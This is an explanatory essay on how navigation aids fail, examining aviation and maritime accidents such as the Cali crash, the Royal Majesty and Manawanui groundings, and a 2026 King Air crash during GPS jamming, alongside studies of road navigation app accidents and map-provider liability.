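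That is a very small allowance for something that had already happened twice. In March 1993, control software failed to reconcile the time references of different groups of satellites, and distance errors grew to as much as 40 metres over two weeks. Civilian users hardly noticed, because the US government was deliberately degrading the signal by about as much. In 2002, a wrong database entry caused errors of up to 16 metres on several satellites at once, which lasted from 28 May to 2 June. The panel replied that GPS's operators had acted to prevent the first fault from recurring, and that receivers using two frequencies would have been immune to the second. Both answers are reasonable, but they address known faults. In January 2016, according to the archived page *GPS Performance*, multiple satellites broadcast anomalous time-offset data for several hours.

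An example shows why this matters so much for very small probabilities. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 that the engineers have overlooked a type of failure, and that this failure would occur on one approach in a hundred. The oversight adds a risk of 10⁻⁶ per approach, five times the total permitted risk. Engineers can't reduce this added risk by calculating more carefully with the faults they already know about. They have to find the overlooked failure, which they usually do only after an incident.

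The panel excluded mistakes in the aircraft's navigation database, such as a wrongly coded approach path, from the calculation because checking satellite signals cannot reveal them and other procedures are supposed to catch them. A receiver can therefore meet every integrity figure in the standard while keeping an aircraft within a metre of a coded path that runs into a hillside.

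## Accident investigations in aviation and at sea

Engineers calculate integrity risk by listing faults and estimating how often they are expected to cause harm. Accident investigators trace the events that led to a wreck, so they can find faults that nobody listed. In the four cases below, two in aircraft and two in ships, the crew had another way to find out where they were or what was steering the craft, but they either missed it or gave it up.

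### American Airlines 965

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines flight 965, a Boeing 757 from Miami, was descending towards Cali, Colombia, with 163 people aboard. Cali's airport lies in a long, narrow valley between mountains that rise to 14,000 feet, and its controller had no radar. The sky was clear and nothing on the aircraft was broken. The fullest account is the *Cali Accident Report* (1996) by Aeronautica Civil, the Colombian aviation authority.

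The controller told the crew to fly to the Cali beacon and to report passing Tulua, the radio beacon where the approach from the north begins. The captain took this as permission to fly straight to Cali and entered a direct route in the flight management system. The software then removed every point between the aircraft and Cali, including Tulua, from the display. Boeing had already written a change that kept such points on the display, but this aircraft did not have it.

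A minute later the controller offered a different runway, which would allow a straight-in landing from the north. The pilots agreed in a four-second exchange. The flight was nearly two hours late, and the captain apparently wanted to protect the cabin crew's rest time. The pilots now had to find the new chart, reprogram the computer, check the result and descend faster, all within a few minutes.

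The captain asked to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon just short of the new runway. The approach chart marked Rozo with the letter R. When a pilot typed R into the computer, it listed 12 beacons, starting with the nearest, but Rozo was not among them. The top entry was Romeo, in Bogotá, some 132 miles from Cali. Colombia had given both beacons the letter R, but the format for navigation databases does not allow duplicates. Jeppesen, which supplied both the charts and the data, had therefore given R to the beacon in the larger city and filed Rozo under its full name. Nobody had told the crew that they had to type ROZO, and one of them chose the top entry.

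The aircraft turned left, towards Bogotá. For about a minute it flew east across the valley, still descending, while the pilots believed they were flying down it. They soon knew something was wrong, and the first officer asked where they were. They then turned right to get back in line with the runway, which by now was on the other side of a ridge. The ground proximity alarm sounded 13 seconds before the cockpit recording ended. The crew applied full power and pulled up, but left the speedbrakes, wing panels that help an aircraft descend, extended. The aircraft hit trees at about 8,900 feet, near the top of the ridge, and 159 people died. Investigators calculated that if the crew had retracted the speedbrakes one second after starting to climb, the aircraft would have been 150 feet higher at that point and might well have cleared the trees.

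The pilots could have caught the mistake before it took effect. In Boeing's simulator, selecting R drew a dashed white line that ran off the map to the east-northeast. The airline required a pilot to verify the coordinates of a new course and get the other pilot's agreement before executing it, but neither pilot did. They also had an area chart showing the high ground. The traditional check of listening to a beacon's Morse code would have failed, because both beacons transmitted R on the same frequency.

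Aeronautica Civil attributes the missed checks mainly to lack of time, but also to training. Airlines had taught pilots that the flight management system either worked or failed completely. Since the displays were working, the captain had reason to think he was making a mistake at the keyboard, which users can usually resolve by trying again. He kept trying to find Tulua, but the display gave him too little information to see that it was behind him. The Cali pilots had probably taken a course in which the airline warned about this situation, using the example of a 1992 crash near Kathmandu, where a Thai Airways crew had also lost track of the terrain while working at their computer.

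The authority assigned all four probable causes to the crew and listed the disappearing route points and the inconsistent names as contributing factors. The evidence for the sequence of events is much stronger than the evidence for ranking the causes this way. A computer that offers a beacon in another city when the pilot types the letter printed on the chart is a strong candidate for a main cause.

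According to the FAA's *Boeing 757-223*, a page on the accident, Cali prompted the requirement for terrain awareness and warning systems in transport aircraft. These systems compare the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and warn of high terrain ahead, whatever mistake took the aircraft there and whoever made it. However, they need a correct position, so spoofing can defeat them too.

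### Royal Majesty

Six months before Cali, on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty ran aground about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on its way from Bermuda to Boston. Its officers thought it was 17 miles from its actual position. None of the 1,509 people aboard was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the accident to a cable.

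The GPS antenna cable ran openly across the roof of the bridge, where someone could trip over it, and it worked loose from the antenna about 52 minutes after the ship sailed. As designed, the receiver switched to dead reckoning from the ship's compass and speed log, chirped for one second, and showed "DR" and "SOL" in small letters on its screen. The screen was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch sat. The receiver also had a connection for a loud external alarm, but the installer had not used it.

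The Raytheon GPS receiver marked every position it sent to the STN Atlas autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot ignored the mark. STN Atlas's designers had assumed that a device identifying itself as a GPS receiver would send either satellite positions or blanks. The industry's data standard gave a receiver no agreed way to signal that it had switched to dead reckoning. Each company's choice made some sense by itself and became dangerous only when a shipyard connected the two machines.

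The autopilot did have an alarm for bad positions. It kept its own dead-reckoning position and compared this with the position from the receiver, and if the two differed by more than 200 metres it sounded loudly. This worked while the receiver had satellites. Once the receiver was on dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and the same speed log. If *p*₀ is the last true position, *s* is the movement those two instruments recorded and *d* is the drift from wind and current, then:

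$$\text{receiver} = p_0 + s \qquad \text{autopilot} = p_0 + s \qquad \text{ship} = p_0 + s + d$$

The alarm tested the difference between the first two quantities, which stayed practically at zero however large *d* became. A drift of 17 miles in about 33 hours averages half a knot. The NTSB estimated that the wind alone could have produced a current of 0.32 knots, which would account for 11 of those miles. The wind also pushed on the ship's tall sides.

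The officers believed that the ship was within 200 metres of its planned track because the display showed it there. They also plotted its position on a paper chart every hour, as the captain required, but they copied the coordinates from the same receiver that fed the display, so the plots could not reveal an error in the displayed position.

The officers could have checked the GPS against the ship's Loran-C receiver, which fixes position from radio stations on land and showed the correct position after the grounding. The second officer regarded it as a backup for use if the GPS failed. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. on the last day and found them about a mile apart. That is hard to believe, because if the ship had drifted steadily, it was already some 14 miles off its track by 5 p.m. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking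 the two. The echo sounder's shallow-water alarm was normally set to sound at 3 metres under the keel, but someone had left it at zero, the setting for harbour. At 3 metres, it might have warned the officers as much as 40 minutes before the ship grounded.

The officers also had evidence from buoys, lights and the water ahead, though some of it was misleading. The chief officer expected to meet a buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and he took a radar target for it because the time, bearing and distance were about right. The target was probably a different buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles from the expected one, but glare from the setting sun kept him from seeing which it was. About half an hour after the second officer took over the watch, lookouts reported a yellow light and then some high red lights. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, which ships in the traffic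 lanes normally cannot see. The second officer never found the next buoy, but he twice told the captain that he had seen it. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". A few minutes after the captain left the bridge for the last time, a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged each of the lookouts' reports but did not act on any of them.

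The NTSB counted his poor conduct among the probable causes. It also explained why three officers and a captain all overlooked two letters on a screen. The GPS had lost its signal before, usually for a few minutes, and each time the autopilot's loud alarm had gone off. The officers had learned to wait for the alarm instead of reading the receiver. The board used a term from researchers, "primary/backup inversion", for this habit of treating the backup warning as the main one. The equipment had worked well for three and a half years, and the board cited experiments showing that people monitor automated systems poorly.

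The NTSB also thought that a failure modes and effects analysis would probably have exposed the weakness before the ship sailed. In such an analysis, engineers work out how the failure of each part would affect the rest of the system. A disconnected antenna is an obvious fault to include. Because the engineers would have had to study the receiver and the autopilot together, as installed, the NTSB recommended a final analysis for each installation.

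### Manawanui

The New Zealand navy ship Manawanui was lost after its crew made a mistake about who had control of it. On 5 October 2024 the ship was surveying a reef on the southern side of Samoa with 75 people aboard. DCN's *Human error caused Manawanui loss* (2024) describes how the crew tried to make a routine turn from a course of 340 degrees towards the east, but the ship did not respond as they intended. It left the survey area and carried on towards land.

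The navy's Court of Inquiry into the sinking of HMNZS Manawanui found that a series of human errors had left the ship's autopilot engaged, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). The crew thought they were steering by hand, so when the ship did not respond they concluded that a thruster had failed, as RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024) reported. They kept trying to steer with the disengaged manual controls.

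Researchers call this mode confusion, in which the operator gives commands that would be right in one mode while the machine is in another. The crew could have checked which system had control, but ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reported that they did not. Their belief in a thruster failure probably helps to explain why. A ship fails to turn whether its thruster is dead or its autopilot is engaged, so every further attempt to turn seemed to confirm what they already believed.

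HMNZS *Manawanui* struck a Samoan reef at 11 knots and travelled another 365 metres, grounding several times, according to Newstalk ZB's *Final report into why HMNZS Manawanui hit Samoan reef and sunk*. The crew took 10 minutes to regain full control of the propulsion, which they did by disengaging the autopilot. At 11 knots a ship covers about 340 metres a minute, so a crew near a reef has very little time to correct a wrong diagnosis. Everyone got off safely, but the ship caught fire and sank the next day.

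The interim findings attributed the direct cause to human error. The court's final report added twelve contributing factors, beginning with training, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's summary, *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025). "Human error" fairly describes a crew leaving an autopilot on, but it doesn't explain well why several people on the bridge failed to notice, and the longer list shows that the court looked for a better explanation.

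### The King Air near Ruidoso

The most recent of the four cases has no official cause yet. Shortly after midnight on 14 May 2026, a Beech King Air C90 air ambulance flying from Roswell to Ruidoso, New Mexico, to collect a patient flew into the Capitan Mountains, killing two pilots and two flight nurses. The night was clear and moonless, and the US military was jamming GPS across the region. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) gives an almost minute-by-minute account of the flight.

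| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23:01 | The crew receive the mission |
| 23:52 | The aircraft leaves Roswell |
| 23:58 | Recorded position broadcasts from the aircraft drop from one every 2 or 3 seconds to about one a minute |
| 00:00 | The controller tells the pilots that they are 1,000 feet too high. They report losing GPS and ask for a heading |
| 00:01 | The controller phones a supervisor to ask that the military stop jamming. The pilots, who had requested a satellite approach, soon ask for the airport's instrument landing system instead |
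| 00:05 | The supervisor contacts the military |
| 00:07 | The position broadcasts return to normal |
| 00:08 | The pilots report Ruidoso in sight, and the controller clears them for a visual approach |
| 00:10 | The supervisor tells the military that it can resume jamming. The broadcasts thin out again, and the aircraft begins to descend |
| 00:14 | The aircraft starts to climb from about 9,400 feet |
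| 00:15 | It hits the mountain at about 9,950 feet |

The crew's briefing included an official notice that GPS might be unavailable within 240 nautical miles of a given point at 10,000 feet, every night until 00:29 local time. The aircraft crashed 14 minutes before that period ended. In *GPS jamming active when King Air struck mountain*, the American pilots' association AOPA points out that the notice gave the area as coded coordinates, which take time to work out, and that the pilots had less than an hour to prepare. AOPA considers it unclear whether they knew about the jamming before take-off.

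The same briefing also listed the airport's automatic weather station as out of service. An altimeter works out height from air pressure, so pilots need the local pressure to set it, and neither of the airport's two instrument approaches was authorised without a local reading. The instrument landing system was the natural backup because it does not need GPS, but the outage meant that its use was not authorised even before the aircraft took off. The preliminary report does not establish whether the pilots had noticed this or why they chose to continue visually.

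It is also unknown where the crew believed they were. The controller had been guiding them north and planned to turn them right for a straight-in approach that kept clear of the mountains. After accepting the visual approach, the crew turned left, directly towards the airport, with the Capitan Mountains between them and it. Pilots on a visual approach are responsible for avoiding terrain.

*Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) quotes John Cox, a retired airline pilot who now heads the company Safety Operating Systems, as saying that "the loss of GPS should not result in the loss of an airplane". He thinks there must be more to the accident, and asks why pilots who could see the runway would fly into a mountain. His statement about GPS is sound as a design principle, since the aircraft still had radar guidance from the controller and could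 have used the instrument landing system in better circumstances. On a moonless night, pilots can see a lit town over a dark ridge without seeing the ridge itself. This may answer Cox's question, but investigators have not said that it happened. Steve Arroyo, a former United Airlines pilot, told Funk that GPS gives pilots precision in tight terrain that conventional navigation may not match. The two views are compatible, because a crew should be able to survive losing GPS, but the loss removes a safety margin they may need if something else goes wrong.

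Several accounts of the crash claim more than the evidence supports. AOPA describes it as apparently the first fatal accident in which GPS interference was a factor, and the University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory's *NTSB Investigates GPS Jamming in New Mexico Plane Crash* (2026) says the NTSB considers jamming a factor. The NTSB has established that the jamming was under way and that the crew reported losing GPS, but not that either caused the crash. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *GPS Interference Testing* (2026), a safety bulletin issued in July, says only that jamming may have contributed to the crew's loss of navigation capability. The NTSB expects to name a cause in its final report in 2027.

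The laboratory offers a plausible reason for the jamming. Todd Humphreys, who has taken part in GPS tests at the nearby White Sands Missile Range, says that some of them use spoofing. The Army surrounds the range with powerful jammers so that the false signals do not mislead passing aircraft, and he thinks the King Air probably met this "cover jamming". If so, the Army deliberately blocked GPS for civilian pilots to keep them from receiving a false position. That is usually the right choice, because a pilot who knows that GPS is unavailable can ask for help, as this crew did within two minutes.

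### Patterns across the cases

The King Air's crew knew that they had lost GPS, but the Royal Majesty's crew had no effective warning for more than a day after the ship's position error passed any reasonable alert limit. This was silent degradation, in which a system loses part of its function while its main display still looks normal. The disappearance of Tulua from the Cali crew's screen was a smaller case. A loud warning is clearly better, but as the King Air shows, the crew must still work out what to do next, and they may have to do it at night in a few minutes.

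Mode confusion occurred on both ships. The Royal Majesty's officers thought their receiver was using satellites when it was on dead reckoning, and the Manawanui's crew thought they were steering when the autopilot was. In both cases, the equipment was in the wrong mode but still appeared to be doing something useful. If the Royal Majesty's receiver had gone blank instead, the officers would have turned to the Loran-C within minutes.

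Wrong data also did the most harm when it was plausible. The letter R matched the chart, and the wreck buoy appeared when the chief officer expected a buoy. If the GPS had placed the Royal Majesty in the middle of Massachusetts, someone would have seen the error and switched it off. People compare a machine's output with what they expect, so they notice large, odd errors much more reliably than errors that fit the plan.

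The map display, the hourly plot and the silent alarm on the Royal Majesty's bridge all depended on one compass and one speed log, so their agreement about the ship's position was no better evidence than any one of them alone. A useful test for any cross-check is whether one fault could make both sources wrong in the same way. The test applies to jamming too. Aircraft broadcast positions that they get from GPS, so the jamming that deprived the King Air's pilots of their own position also reduced the position data that others could receive from the aircraft. The controller's radar did not depend on GPS, so the controller could still give the pilots headings.

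### A causal sequence without a rate

Investigators can establish a sequence of events in great detail. The Cali aircraft's flight recorder did not store what the pilots typed, but investigators recovered a circuit card from the wreckage and read the planned route from its memory. The route included R, with Bogotá's coordinates. They then entered R in a simulator and watched the simulated aircraft turn towards Bogotá. On the Royal Majesty, an automatic log of engine settings also recorded course and speed from the GPS. From 13:11 on the first day, it showed a constant speed of 12.7 knots and a course that jumped between 197 degrees and due north, while the ship was steering 336 degrees. The NTSB used these meaningless figures to determine when the satellite data had stopped for good.

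None of this gives a rate. Suppose that pilots pick a wrong beacon once in 10,000 selections and fail to catch the mistake in time once in 1,000. Or suppose that they pick a wrong one only once in a million selections but miss it one time in ten:

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-1} = 10^{-7}$$

A crash like Cali could happen because pilots often select the wrong beacon but usually notice, or because they rarely select the wrong one but the error is hard to notice. Both suppositions lead to one disaster in 10 million selections, so the crash fits either equally well. If the error is common, renaming the beacons would prevent many close calls. If it is rare but hard to notice, a better display or a terrain warning matters more. To tell which is true, someone would have to count the wrong selections that pilots corrected, which don't lead to crash investigations.

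Even a large collection of cases gives limited evidence about the safety of relying on GPS. *Analysis of Adverse Events in Identifying GPS Human Factors Issues*, by Adams, Hwoschinsky and Adams, found 58 accidents and incidents in US records for 1990 to 1999 whose descriptions mentioned GPS, but only 10 were related to it. In one, a pilot busy programming a flight plan climbed into another aircraft. Of 130 voluntary reports by pilots that mentioned GPS, 86 described problems with using it in flight. The collection is good evidence of the kinds of mistakes pilots make, such as forgetting that they have a backup or trying to reprogram the unit in the air. But it does not count the flights on which GPS worked or the pilots it kept from getting lost.

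Investigators rarely examine successes. On 20 December 2025, a King Air B200 landed in Colorado using Garmin's Autoland, an emergency system that can choose an airport, fly there and land without a pilot. Thurber (2025), in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, reported that the aircraft had left Aspen with two pilots aboard and suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet, a height at which pressure loss can leave a crew unconscious. The FAA's statement, in AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes*, said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control and that the aircraft landed safely near Denver. Garmin confirmed that this was the system's first use outside tests and demonstrations. Thurber (2025), in *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation*, noted that the aircraft was fit to fly to Oklahoma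 City the next day, at 11,000 feet.

The system handled a real emergency, but neither pilot was incapacitated. They might well have landed safely on their own, so the landing doesn't show that the system saved two lives. One landing is also very weak evidence of reliability, because even a system that works only one time in twenty could succeed on its first use. Garmin's tests are much better evidence of how often it works.

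The landing made the news because it was the first of its kind. *La prima volta dell'Autoland*, a post on an Italian aviation forum, quotes a statement the NTSB made at the time, saying it was collecting information to decide whether the landing met its criteria for an investigation. Later landings of this kind may be recorded only in a maintenance log. If regulators want to know how often automatic landing works in real emergencies, they will need operators to report every activation, including those that end safely.

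## Collected reports of accidents involving road navigation apps

When a driver follows an app into a river, there is rarely an inquiry like the one after Cali. The police write up the crash, and a local paper may print the driver's explanation. In the mid-2010s, Lin, Kuehl and colleagues at three universities asked the NTSB, the US road safety regulator and the police in Minneapolis and Aachen whether they kept a list of accidents involving navigation devices. None did, so the team made one from newspaper stories. *Understanding "Death by GPS"* (2017) describes 158 incidents, in which 52 people died.

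### A list made from newspapers

The method comes from public health, where researchers had used press reports to study murder-suicides and collisions between wheelchairs and cars because these events weren't recorded separately in any official dataset. Lin and colleagues searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories published since 2010, and adjusted their keywords until about four results in ten were relevant. That gave them 408 articles, and 158 remained after they removed opinion columns and duplicate reports of the same event.

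Two of the researchers, both trained in geography and computer science, then sorted the incidents by type, seriousness, road surface, weather and technical cause. To test their consistency, both read the same 40 articles. Their agreement on technical cause, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.79, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good agreement, but it shows only that two experts drew the same conclusions from the same articles. If a reporter had misunderstood why a car ended up on a railway line, both experts would probably have repeated the mistake.

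Crashes made up 57 percent of the incidents. In another 20 percent, a vehicle got stuck or stranded, often on a dirt road in bad weather. The rest were long detours, trespassing, and driving on the wrong side of the road. The number of fatal incidents is 45 in the paper's text but 44 in its table. The table is probably right, because with 44 the four grades of seriousness add up to the total of 158 incidents.

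The coders left the technical cause blank when a story said too little. They could assign one in 120 cases:

| What went wrong | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Road attributes missing or wrong | 64 |
| Spoken or on-screen instructions inadequate | 18 |
| Route preference wrong, or unclear to the driver | 18 |
| Wrong choice between similar place names | 8 |
| Place name linked to the wrong coordinates | 7 |
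| Roads or other objects missing or wrong | 5 |

Missing or wrong map attributes account for 53 percent of the incidents with a known cause, or about 40 percent of all 158 incidents. Missing or wrong roads account for only 4 percent of the known causes. The maps usually showed the road but lacked some fact about it that would have kept the driver away. In 30 cases that fact was a physical feature of the road, such as its width or surface, and in 17 it was the height of a bridge or other obstacle. Trucks were especially prone to this problem.

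The consequences could be severe even when the software did what the driver asked. A Canadian couple chose the "shortest path" option and ended up on a little-maintained road in rural Nevada. They were there for 49 days, and the husband died. A British family in Australia took a dirt road that looked like a good shortcut on their device and spent four days stuck in mud after torrential rain. Other mistakes resembled the Cali crew's choice of the wrong R. A group of skiers heading for La Plagne, a resort in the Alps, arrived at Plagne, 715 kilometres away.

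Lin and colleagues concluded that map companies were adding roads faster than they were recording what those roads were like. They suggested leaving a road off the map until its surface and clearance height were known, but this could remove some residents' only way home. Keeping the road but giving it a risk penalty, as in the earlier route-risk calculation, would protect drivers who don't know it and still let the app direct residents home. Lin and colleagues also recommended taking the vehicle and the weather into account, so that an app would not send an ordinary car down a dirt road after 20 centimetres of rain.

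### What the list leaves out

Position error did not appear as a cause in any of the stories. Earlier research had found it to be a common annoyance in everyday driving, so its absence suggests that when an app places drivers a street away, they usually notice the error or avoid an accident despite it. But newspapers are a poor source for detecting position errors, because a reporter can't see a 15-metre error the way they can see a low bridge.

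In a few cases, the app may have hidden an error in the car's position. Navigation apps use map matching, which moves the reported position onto the nearest road to correct small errors. In three incidents a driver turned onto a railway track beside a road, and Lin and colleagues think the software probably kept showing the car on the road. Map matching may also have hidden the mistake from some drivers who were on the wrong side of a divided highway. All of these incidents happened in the evening, when it was harder to check the screen against the view outside.

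The fatal incidents also differ from the incidents as a whole. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. In one, a driver killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. A complete set of road attributes would not have prevented that death, so the 53 percent figure is a poor guide to the causes of fatal incidents, though it does show what goes wrong with routes.

Newspapers are more likely to report deaths than inconveniences, so the list probably exaggerates the share of incidents that were fatal. Lin and colleagues point out that it can also miss deaths, because a crash is left out if the driver dies alone and nobody knows that the phone was giving directions. About 97 percent of the articles came from five English-speaking countries. As with the aviation reports that mentioned GPS, there is no count of the trips that went well, so the 52 deaths cannot be turned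 into a risk per journey.

Single-vehicle crashes made up 57 percent of the crashes on the paper's list, but only 15 percent of police-reported crashes in a US national sample. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and overhead bridges made up 42 percent of the list and less than 2 percent of the national sample. Lin and colleagues infer that navigation devices are associated with a different kind of crash. They may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are more likely to ask about a driver's route when a truck is wedged under a bridge than after a rear-end collision at a junction. Devices could contribute to thousands of ordinary crashes without any reporter thinking to mention them.

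The finding that 78 percent of incidents involved people away from home has a similar weakness. The coders could tell whether the driver was local in only 63 percent of the stories, and people use navigation more in unfamiliar places.

### The same gaps a decade later

The newest stories on the list are now about ten years old. Google has since added surface condition to its road network, and its route weights reflect which roads drivers choose, so it should be less likely to send an ordinary car down a logging track than it was in 2012. Recent cases show that the same mechanism still operates, though they cannot establish whether such accidents have become rarer.

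In February 2026, navigation directions led an Amazon delivery driver onto the Broomway, a tidal path on the English coast, on the way to Foulness Island, a military testing area. The path is about six miles long, and walkers should use it only with a guide who knows the mudflats. The driver abandoned the van as the water rose, and a farmer later helped to recover it. Mint, an Indian newspaper, quotes the coastguard as saying that the route is not for vehicles. A map of such a path has to record that vehicles may not use it and that it is under the sea for part of each day.

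In December 2024, according to Mint, three friends on their way to a wedding in northern India followed Google Maps onto a track beside a canal, where their car reached a broken bridge and fell 15 feet into the dry canal bed. None of them was seriously hurt. In Herisau, Switzerland, drivers looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel hiking trail that is closed to vehicles. SNSF says they follow the directions instead of the signs. The drivers are at fault, but because the mistake keeps recurring, correcting the map would help more than blaming them.

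Temporary closures are harder because a map can become outdated within hours. During the 2024 cycling world championships in Zurich, the city police blamed some of the traffic chaos on wrong route suggestions from Google Maps. A human driver who meets a barrier can turn back, but a driverless taxi has to recognise the closure itself, and some have driven into closed roads.

### Directions into oncoming traffic

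In seven of the incidents Lin and colleagues list, the driver travelled a long distance on the wrong side of the road. One woman drove 48 kilometres that way after taking the wrong motorway ramp. Another, driving at night, was told at a roundabout to take the first left turn. She died after taking the first road on the left, a motorway exit ramp, instead of the first legal turn. The computer's route may have been correct, but the spoken instruction did not distinguish between the two roads. A similar failure occurred where a motorway ramp ran beside a railway. A driver told to turn right turned onto the tracks, and ten kilometres later a train destroyed his car, though he jumped out in time.

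A Polish case from July 2026 differs because the instruction itself was dangerous. A new section of the S1 expressway bypasses the town of Węgierska Górka through two tunnels. In the section's first nine months, the road authorities recorded four cases of drivers turning round just before the tunnels and driving back against the traffic. Polsat News' *Groźne manewry i jazda po prąd. Drogowcy znaleźli winnego chaosu na S1* reports that the national road agency then checked what Google Maps told drivers there.

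The app instructed a driver coming from Bielsko-Biała who missed the exit for the town to make a U-turn on the expressway. If the driver carried on, the app repeated the instruction near the next junction, where the road enters the tunnels. A safe route would have continued to the next exit and come back from there. The most likely explanation is that the map lacked a ban on turning or contained a connection between the carriageways that ordinary drivers may not use, but the agency's check of the instructions does not show which.

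Investigators found a bad instruction at the place where the drivers turned, which is stronger evidence than a driver's excuse after the event. It does not establish that all four were following the app, and the agency treats Google Maps as the probable source. The police still hold the drivers responsible, with some justification, since anyone on an expressway can see that a U-turn is illegal and dangerous. But the app can repeat the same instruction to thousands of drivers at the mouth of a tunnel, and it is dangerous even if only a few follow it.

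### Sending traffic down minor roads

An app can also add danger even when the road it recommends is open, correctly mapped and wide enough for a car. *Traffic jam by GPS* (Schade, Savino and colleagues, 2024) used Lin and colleagues' method to study how navigation affects people living along the route. Of its 90 news stories, 59 described apps moving traffic off main roads onto smaller ones. In one, from 2022, a lorry got stuck on railway tracks in the Kent village of East Farleigh. Nine stories reported accidents.

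Nine is a small number from fourteen years of news, and it does not measure the danger. A crash on a back street is hard to trace to an app, since the driver might have known the shortcut already. Casualty statistics offer a way round this, and the British road safety charity IAM RoadSmart has used them to urge drivers to ignore such diversions. BNNVARA, a Dutch broadcaster, reports that more than half of motorists get suggestions of alternative routes when they are on a busy motorway. It also gives the British government figures behind the warning. In 2024, country roads carried 45 percent of Britain's traffic but had 60 percent of its road deaths. Per mile driven, the death rate there compared with all other roads was:

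$$\frac{60/45}{40/55} \approx 1.8$$

At that ratio, five and a half miles of country road would be as deadly as ten miles elsewhere, so a diversion onto country roads would have to cut the distance by almost half to keep the risk the same. Diversions around a jam save time, but they seldom shorten the route that much.

The figure is a rough guide at best. BNNVARA refers to country lanes, but lanes alone could hardly carry 45 percent of a nation's traffic, so the category must include fast rural main roads. The comparison group mixes motorways with city streets, while a driver who leaves a jam is coming off a motorway. Measuring the effect of a diversion properly would require comparing drivers who took the app's shortcut with drivers who stayed in the queue. IAM RoadSmart's advice is still sensible when the app offers to save two or three minutes by using a single-track lane in the dark,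 because the saving is trivial and the driver does not know the road.

Some of the added risk falls on people outside the car. Schade and colleagues cite a 2022 report in *The Guardian* that, per mile driven in London, vehicles are 17 percent more likely to kill or seriously injure a pedestrian on minor roads than on major roads. In response to such risks, the Dutch municipality of Altena is closing roads in four villages beside the A27 motorway to through traffic during the morning rush, and adding speed humps and narrower carriageways.

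*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome using GPS data and routes from leading providers. As more drivers followed the recommendations, traffic converged on fewer roads, and when every driver followed them, the variety of routes fell by up to 14 percent. Apps can divert traffic onto side streets and still concentrate it. If an app sends everyone down the same quick side street, that street may become much busier while neighbouring ones become quieter. The simulation measured traffic and emissions, so it doesn't show whether the recommended roads were safer or more dangerous than the ones drivers would have chosen themselves.

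### The bridge at Hickory and the question of blame

On the night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson stayed behind to clean up after his daughter's ninth birthday party in Hickory, North Carolina, and then followed Google Maps home. It was dark and raining. The ten-minute route crossed Snow Creek on a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. His Jeep went off the edge and he drowned. Schoenbaum (2023) reported that Paxson's family had sued Google for negligence in September 2023, claiming that the company knew of the collapse and had failed to update its map. The family says a local resident reported the collapse twice in 2020 through the app's form for suggesting corrections.

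There were no barriers or warning signs that night, so the usual reply that drivers should look where they are going is weak here. According to Mahoning Matters' *Dad of 2 died after driving off collapsed bridge, family says*, the Highway Patrol said barricades had once stood there but had been removed after vandalism. Paxson probably saw nothing until it was too late, unlike a driver on the S1, who could see what was wrong with the instruction.

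The bridge's owners bear much of the responsibility, since a solid barrier would have protected every driver, including those without a phone. But neither the state nor the local authorities maintained the bridge, and the company that developed the land had dissolved. When nobody maintains a road, the map may be the only warning for drivers who don't know the area. The family has sued Google as well as the alleged owners.

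Google could easily have provided that warning by removing one link from its network. WCNC Charlotte compared screenshots and found that MapQuest, a rival app, showed a gap in the road where Google Maps showed none. The family also argues that Google's traffic data should have shown that nobody had driven across since 2013. A quiet lane can go for days without a phone crossing it, but nine years without traffic is strong evidence that the road is impassable. Combined with two reports from a resident, that evidence should have made someone check.

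The law is less clear on whether a map company has to check. Google won an earlier American case brought by a pedestrian named Rosenberg, who was hit by a car while following Google's walking directions. She argued that the company was acting as her personal adviser because it had worked out a route for her own trip. Warner Norcross + Judd's *Google Maps Shows the Path to Avoiding Liability for User Injuries* explains that the court instead treated Google Maps as a mass-market publication, even though people consult it individually. Publishers are much less likely than advisers to be held liable for negligence.

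That comparison fits the Hickory case badly, because a publisher cannot correct printed atlases it has already sold, while Google calculates each route afresh and can change the next one. If the family is right about the reports, people had also warned Google about this particular bridge, which is a much stronger reason to expect it to act than a general duty to get every road right.

Injured drivers might also be able to sue under product liability law, which can make a manufacturer liable for a defect without proof of carelessness. But Sanchez (2025), in *Are Apps Products?*, notes that no American appeals court has directly decided whether consumer software is a product, and that trial courts disagree. Trial courts have generally rejected product liability claims over an app's content. Some judges now examine an app's functions one by one, and Sanchez would count any function with a consumer-facing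 interface as a product. Under that approach, a court might treat a bridge shown on the map as content, and the system that receives and reviews reports of collapsed bridges as a function that can be defective.

Europe has settled part of this by legislation. Polsat News states that a software maker has no civil or criminal liability for what a driver decides to do. That position will be harder to maintain under the EU's new product liability directive. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). Its recitals, which Lexaris reproduces, class software as a product however the maker supplies it, but they exclude information.

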